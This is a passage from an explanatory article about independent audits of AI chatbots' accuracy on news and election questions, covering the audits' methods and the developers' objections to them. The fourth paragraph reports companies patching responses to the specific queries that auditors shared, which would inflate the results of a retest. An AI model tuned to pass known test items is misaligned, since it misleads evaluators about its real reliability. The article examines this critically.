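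The Star reported that Anthropic asked to review the data behind NewsBench and that the other three developers did not comment. When Statement asked the chatbots themselves, ChatGPT replied that NewsBench measures how closely an answer follows professional newsroom standards, not how close it is to the truth. A chatbot's reply isn't its developer's position, but this is a reasonable criticism of the neutrality and source scores. It applies less to errors such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation.

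Google disagreed with NPR's method, saying that many "failed" responses contained useful context and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. OpenAI and Anthropic also disputed parts of the midterm findings that NPR reported in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). NewsGuard defends leading questions by arguing that real users often arrive with false assumptions. A test made entirely of propaganda can show how chatbots answer people who have already seen the propaganda, but it can't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

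Developers also object that auditors don't always test the product people use. In 2024 Meta called the election experts' analysis "meaningless" because they had reached its model through an API, a connection meant for software developers, rather than through Meta's own chatbot. Forum AI also used APIs. It gave all four models the same instruction to be accurate and concise, turned on web search and chose a high level of reasoning effort. These settings make the comparison fairer, but someone using a free chatbot may get a worse answer.

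Companies sometimes change how their systems respond to the specific questions an auditor shows them. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared, and Google said it had already updated some responses. Users who ask those questions benefit, but a second test with the same questions would overstate the system's improvement. New questions of the same kind would be a better check.

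Developers have since replaced the models in all these audits, so the rankings don't reliably show which chatbot to use now. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year, which could show whether newer models still give outdated answers about voting and benefits.
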